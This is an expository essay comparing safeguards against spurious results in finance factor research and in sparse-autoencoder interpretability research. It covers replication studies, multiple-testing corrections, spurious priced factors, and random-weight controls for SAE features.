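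Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, are more optimistic. If all published factors were noise that happened to pass a t-statistic of 1.96, only about 5 percent would exceed 3. Chen and Zimmermann studied 156 published strategies and found that their returns vary too much for noise to explain. They estimate that correcting for publication bias lowers the returns by only 12 percent, and that a hurdle of 1.8 is enough for predictors that can survive journal review. These estimates don't help someone who has just searched through hundreds of new candidates, because no journal has reviewed those candidates.

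### Why replication rates differ

Rebuilding published factors can also reveal artefacts. In the published version of *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) rebuilt 452 anomalies, patterns in average returns that standard theory does not predict. Of these, 65 percent failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96 and 82 percent failed to reach 2.78. Among anomalies related to trading frictions, such as low liquidity, 96 percent failed to reach 1.96.

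Hou and colleagues attribute the difference from the original studies mainly to microcaps, stocks whose market value is below the 20th percentile of NYSE stocks. Microcaps make up about 60 percent of all US stocks but only 3 percent of the market's value. Suppose a strategy earns 1 percent a month in microcaps and nothing in other stocks. Its measured monthly return is 0.60 percent if all stocks are weighted equally, but 0.03 percent if they are weighted by market value. Hou and colleagues use value weights and argue that high trading costs prevent investors from capturing most of the profits in microcaps. A pattern confined to microcaps can still be real, even if nobody can profit from it.

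*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using 153 factors and data from 93 countries. It shows step by step how the share of factors that replicate changes with the method.

| Step | Share that replicates |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors and different construction | 55.6% |
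| Leave out factors that were not significant in the original studies | 61.3% |
| Test alpha instead of the raw average return | 82.4% |
| Correct for multiple testing with a standard method | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of that correction | 82.4% |
| Apply the Bayesian model to all 93 countries | 82.4% |

Most of the gap comes from the sample and construction, which add 21 percentage points, and the switch to alpha, which adds another 21. Leaving out factors that were never significant adds 6. The Bayesian model gives the same rate as uncorrected tests.

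Jensen and colleagues build their factors by comparing the top and bottom thirds of stocks. Hou and colleagues compare the top and bottom tenths, which contain fewer stocks and so tend to have noisier returns. Jensen and colleagues also limit the weight of the largest companies and hold every portfolio for one month. Hou and colleagues test many of their signals over one, six and twelve months and count each version separately, so a signal that works only briefly can add one success and two failures to the total.

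Here alpha is the return that exposure to the market does not explain. Suppose a factor earns 1 percent a year and has a market exposure of −0.5, while the market earns 6 percent above the risk-free rate. The factor's expected return from its market exposure is −3 percent a year, so its alpha is 4 percent. Jensen and colleagues argue that alpha is the right measure of an anomaly because, in theory, some strategies, such as buying stocks with low market exposure, will have a high alpha and a raw return near zero. The argument is reasonable, but it changes what counts as a success. The success rate also depends on the benchmark. When Hou and colleagues measured 161 significant anomalies against their own model, which adds size, investment and profitability factors to the market factor, 115 of the alphas were insignificant.

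### Evidence from similar factors

The Bayesian model matters for a different reason. It treats alphas as centred on zero and lets each factor borrow evidence from similar ones. If an analyst considers one factor alone, the model's estimate of its alpha is

κ × (estimated alpha), where κ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/T)

Here τ measures how far alphas typically lie from zero, σ is the factor's volatility after removing market movements, and T is the number of years. With τ = 2 percent, σ = 10 percent and 50 years of data, κ is 0.67, so an estimated alpha of 3 percent shrinks to 2 percent. The shrunken estimate is 1.73 times its posterior standard deviation, which is too low to count as a discovery.

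Suppose a second factor from the same theme also has an estimated alpha of 3 percent. For simplicity, assume that both factors have the same true alpha and that their returns have a correlation of 0.58, the value Jensen and colleagues use for factors within a theme. The estimate of their shared alpha rises to 2.15 percent, or 2.02 times its uncertainty, and both factors count as discoveries. If the second factor's estimated alpha had been zero, the estimate for both would have been 1.08 percent. On this view, a large factor zoo can strengthen the evidence for its members, whereas in Harvey and colleagues' framework every extra factor is another chance for error.

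Borrowing evidence can mislead if researchers published the luckiest versions of each idea. When Jensen and colleagues adjusted the model's starting assumptions for publication bias, the US replication rate fell only to 81.5 percent, and to 79.8 percent under an even more cautious assumption. Data from other countries are a better safeguard, since most of the original studies did not use them. However, the global figure weights countries by stock market size, so US data still strongly influence it.

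Jensen and colleagues also sorted the factors into 13 themes, such as value and momentum. In every theme except size and low leverage, more than half of the factors replicated. The evidence therefore makes it unlikely that most published factors are luck, but it does not support treating them as 153 separate forces. Replication also does not determine which axes to use. When the bank and mining factors have premia of 3 and 1 percent, the market and spread factors have non-zero premia too, so all four will replicate with enough data.

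### Factors that have nothing to do with returns

Corrections for multiple testing work only if each test is sound. In 1999 Raymond Kan and Chu Zhang showed that the two-pass method, which regresses average returns on estimated exposures, can make a factor unrelated to returns look priced.

Suppose an analyst uses rainfall in a distant city to explain the returns of the four assets, where banks earn 5 percent on average and miners 3 percent. The true exposures are all zero, but estimates from a finite sample almost never are. By chance, rainfall might have moved slightly with bank shares and slightly against mining shares, giving estimated exposures of 0.02 and −0.02. With a premium of 50 percent per unit of exposure, this difference of 0.04 accounts for the whole gap of 2 percentage points in average returns, so rainfall appears to explain them perfectly.

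The premium can still be statistically significant when the exposures are tiny, because halving all of them would double both the premium and its usual standard error, leaving the t-statistic unchanged. In the common version of the test, this t-statistic is the same as that of a portfolio that holds each asset in proportion to its estimated exposure minus the average exposure. Here that portfolio buys banks and sells miners. Banks do earn more than miners, so a longer sample tends to make the premium look more significant. More data can therefore make this mistake more likely when the model leaves out the factors that matter.

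The analyst could expose the problem by estimating the exposures separately in each half of the sample, since exposures that arise by chance should not match across the two halves. The size of the premium is also a warning, because 50 percent per unit is hard to believe.

### Portfolios that share a few factors

A factor can also be correlated with returns and still appear to explain them better than it does. In 2010 Jonathan Lewellen, Stefan Nagel and Jay Shanken pointed out that the 25 portfolios sorted by size and value are a very easy test, because three factors explain nearly all their common movement and most of the differences in their average returns. Almost any three variables with some correlation to those factors can therefore appear to explain the average returns.

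The banks and miners show why. Suppose an analyst proposes electricity demand and car sales as factors. Both have a weak correlation with the industry factors and none with the noise of individual stocks. Banks have exposures of 0.1 and 0.05 to the two variables, and miners have exposures of 0.02 and 0.2. Above the risk-free rate of 2 percent, banks earn 3 percent and miners 1 percent. Premia of 28.9 percent for electricity demand and 2.1 percent for car sales reproduce both figures exactly:

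0.1 × 28.9 + 0.05 × 2.1 = 3 and 0.02 × 28.9 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 1

This is another case of the rotation problem, because the new exposures are an invertible mixture of the original loadings and so explain average returns equally well. The fit shows that electricity demand and car sales together carry information about the space spanned by the original factors, but it does not show that investors care about either one as a source of risk.

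Lewellen and colleagues recommended adding portfolios formed in other ways, such as by industry, and checking whether the premia are plausible in size. For example, a tradable contract on electricity demand that earned 2 percent above the risk-free rate would contradict the estimate of 28.9 percent.

Feng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting and Testing Asset Pricing Models*, make the test harder by requiring a model to explain the factors it leaves out. Using 97 factors and US returns from 1973 to 2021, they started from seven existing models, all of which failed this test. They then added the factors that each model explained worst and removed any that became redundant. All seven starting points led to the same eight factors, including the market, size and a version of value. The resulting model's Sharpe ratio was 2.73 over the whole period and 1.53 in an out-of-sample test on the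 most recent 16 years. The result did not depend on which of the seven models they started from, but every search used the same returns and candidate factors, and a different set of candidates could lead to a different eight factors.

### Features of an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good explanations of SAE features require a network that has learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with either the weights from before training or random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

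A separate control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, so the network had no consistent information about which words were in its input.

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with noisy inputs scored little better than guessing. In the smallest models, features from random weights scored lower than those from trained weights. Reconstruction metrics were also often similar for trained and random weights.

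The explanations of the random networks' features were not wrong. Many of those features responded to only one or a few tokens, and if a feature is active only on the word "bank", the label "the word bank" is accurate whether or not the network has learned anything. The sparsity comes from the text, since any given word is absent from most places. If the input has the form x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, multiplying it by a matrix of random weights W gives

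Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the sparse code z stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. A real network also has non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in simplified experiments that these may even increase apparent sparsity. They do not determine which effect matters more.

Trained and random networks did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features came to represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it generally stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing there. They also cite earlier studies in which comparisons with random networks were more favourable to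 SAEs, one using single-layer language models and another using models trained on chess.

Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control on GPT-2. The explanations again scored well with random weights, but the two networks differed clearly in how often their features recurred across seeds. The trained network had a large group of features that recurred in nearly every run, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. In the random network, this group almost disappeared and most features were unstable.

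One possible reason is that the SAEs had too few features to give each token its own. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and each SAE had 16,384 features if the random network used the same settings as the main experiment. Random weights give the tokens unrelated directions, so nothing in the network determines which tokens should share a feature or have none, and the result may differ between runs. If so, an SAE with enough features for every token might be stable even for a random network. Stability would then show that the text has a fixed structure, but it would not show that the network had learned anything from the text.

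Explanations still carry some information about stability. In the trained GPT-2, a perfect explanation score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features also mention spelling more often. In a test with 50 stable and 50 unstable features, GPT-5 told the two kinds apart with 88 percent accuracy from the explanations alone, so the content of an explanation can be more informative than its score.

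### Safeguards in the two fields

Researchers in both fields can check for artefacts with new data and with null models, which show what results look like when there is nothing to find. The tools that work best differ between the two fields.

| Safeguard | Factors | Features |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Later years, other countries | New text, new training runs, other networks |
| Null model | Random or resampled data | The same network with random weights |
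| Correction for search | Higher hurdles, pooled estimates | No standard method |
| Intervention | Rarely possible | Changing a feature and observing the output |

In finance, a factor's lower returns in new data can be hard to interpret. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff, who found that factor returns were 26 percent lower after the original sample period and 58 percent lower after publication. Luck in the original sample would cause such a decline, but so would investors who read about a factor and traded on it. The Bayesian model predicts some decline even for real factors, although the actual decline was somewhat larger.

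A network's weights don't change when a researcher publishes a feature. New text is plentiful, but it mainly tests the feature's label. Gerasimov and colleagues scored explanations on text that the labelling model had not seen, and features of the random network still did well. The closest counterpart to testing a factor in another country is looking for the feature in a separately trained network. Finding it there would be good evidence that it is not an accident of one training run. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence against the feature, just as a factor for Israeli stocks may be real without having a counterpart in Germany.

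Interpretability researchers have an advantage in building null models, since they can build a network that differs from the original only in its weights. Nobody can create a stock market without priced risks, so financial researchers have to use statistical substitutes, but these can still change how a result looks. In Walter and colleagues' study, the 160 stock factors accounted for 91 percent of the variance of the 20 option factors. With only 234 months of data, 160 series of pure noise would account for about 69 percent, so the 91 percent is weaker evidence that the option factors are redundant than it first appears.

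Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Lucky Factors*, developed a method to choose among many candidate factors when some may be products of data mining. It adjusts the candidates so that none has any explanatory power, resamples the data many times, and records the best result each time. With 100 independent, worthless factors, the best t-statistic would typically be about 2.7 and would exceed 3.5 in roughly one search in twenty. An analyst can compare the best t-statistic from the original data with these figures instead of the usual 1.96.

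SAE researchers could make the same kind of correction within one dictionary, where every feature is recorded. Gerasimov and colleagues tested each explanation on 14 passages. If the evaluating model had guessed each answer by coin toss, it would on average have got all 14 right for one of the 16,384 features. Such luck cannot explain high average scores, but it could explain a few striking examples chosen from a large dictionary.

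Correcting for the search is harder when it extends across layers, designs and seeds, because nobody outside the project knows how many SAEs the researchers trained. Harvey and colleagues could estimate the number of unpublished factors from the t-statistics of the published ones, but SAE studies have no equally standard statistic. Someone who reports a deception feature after examining 20 SAEs should therefore also say how many of the 20 lacked one.
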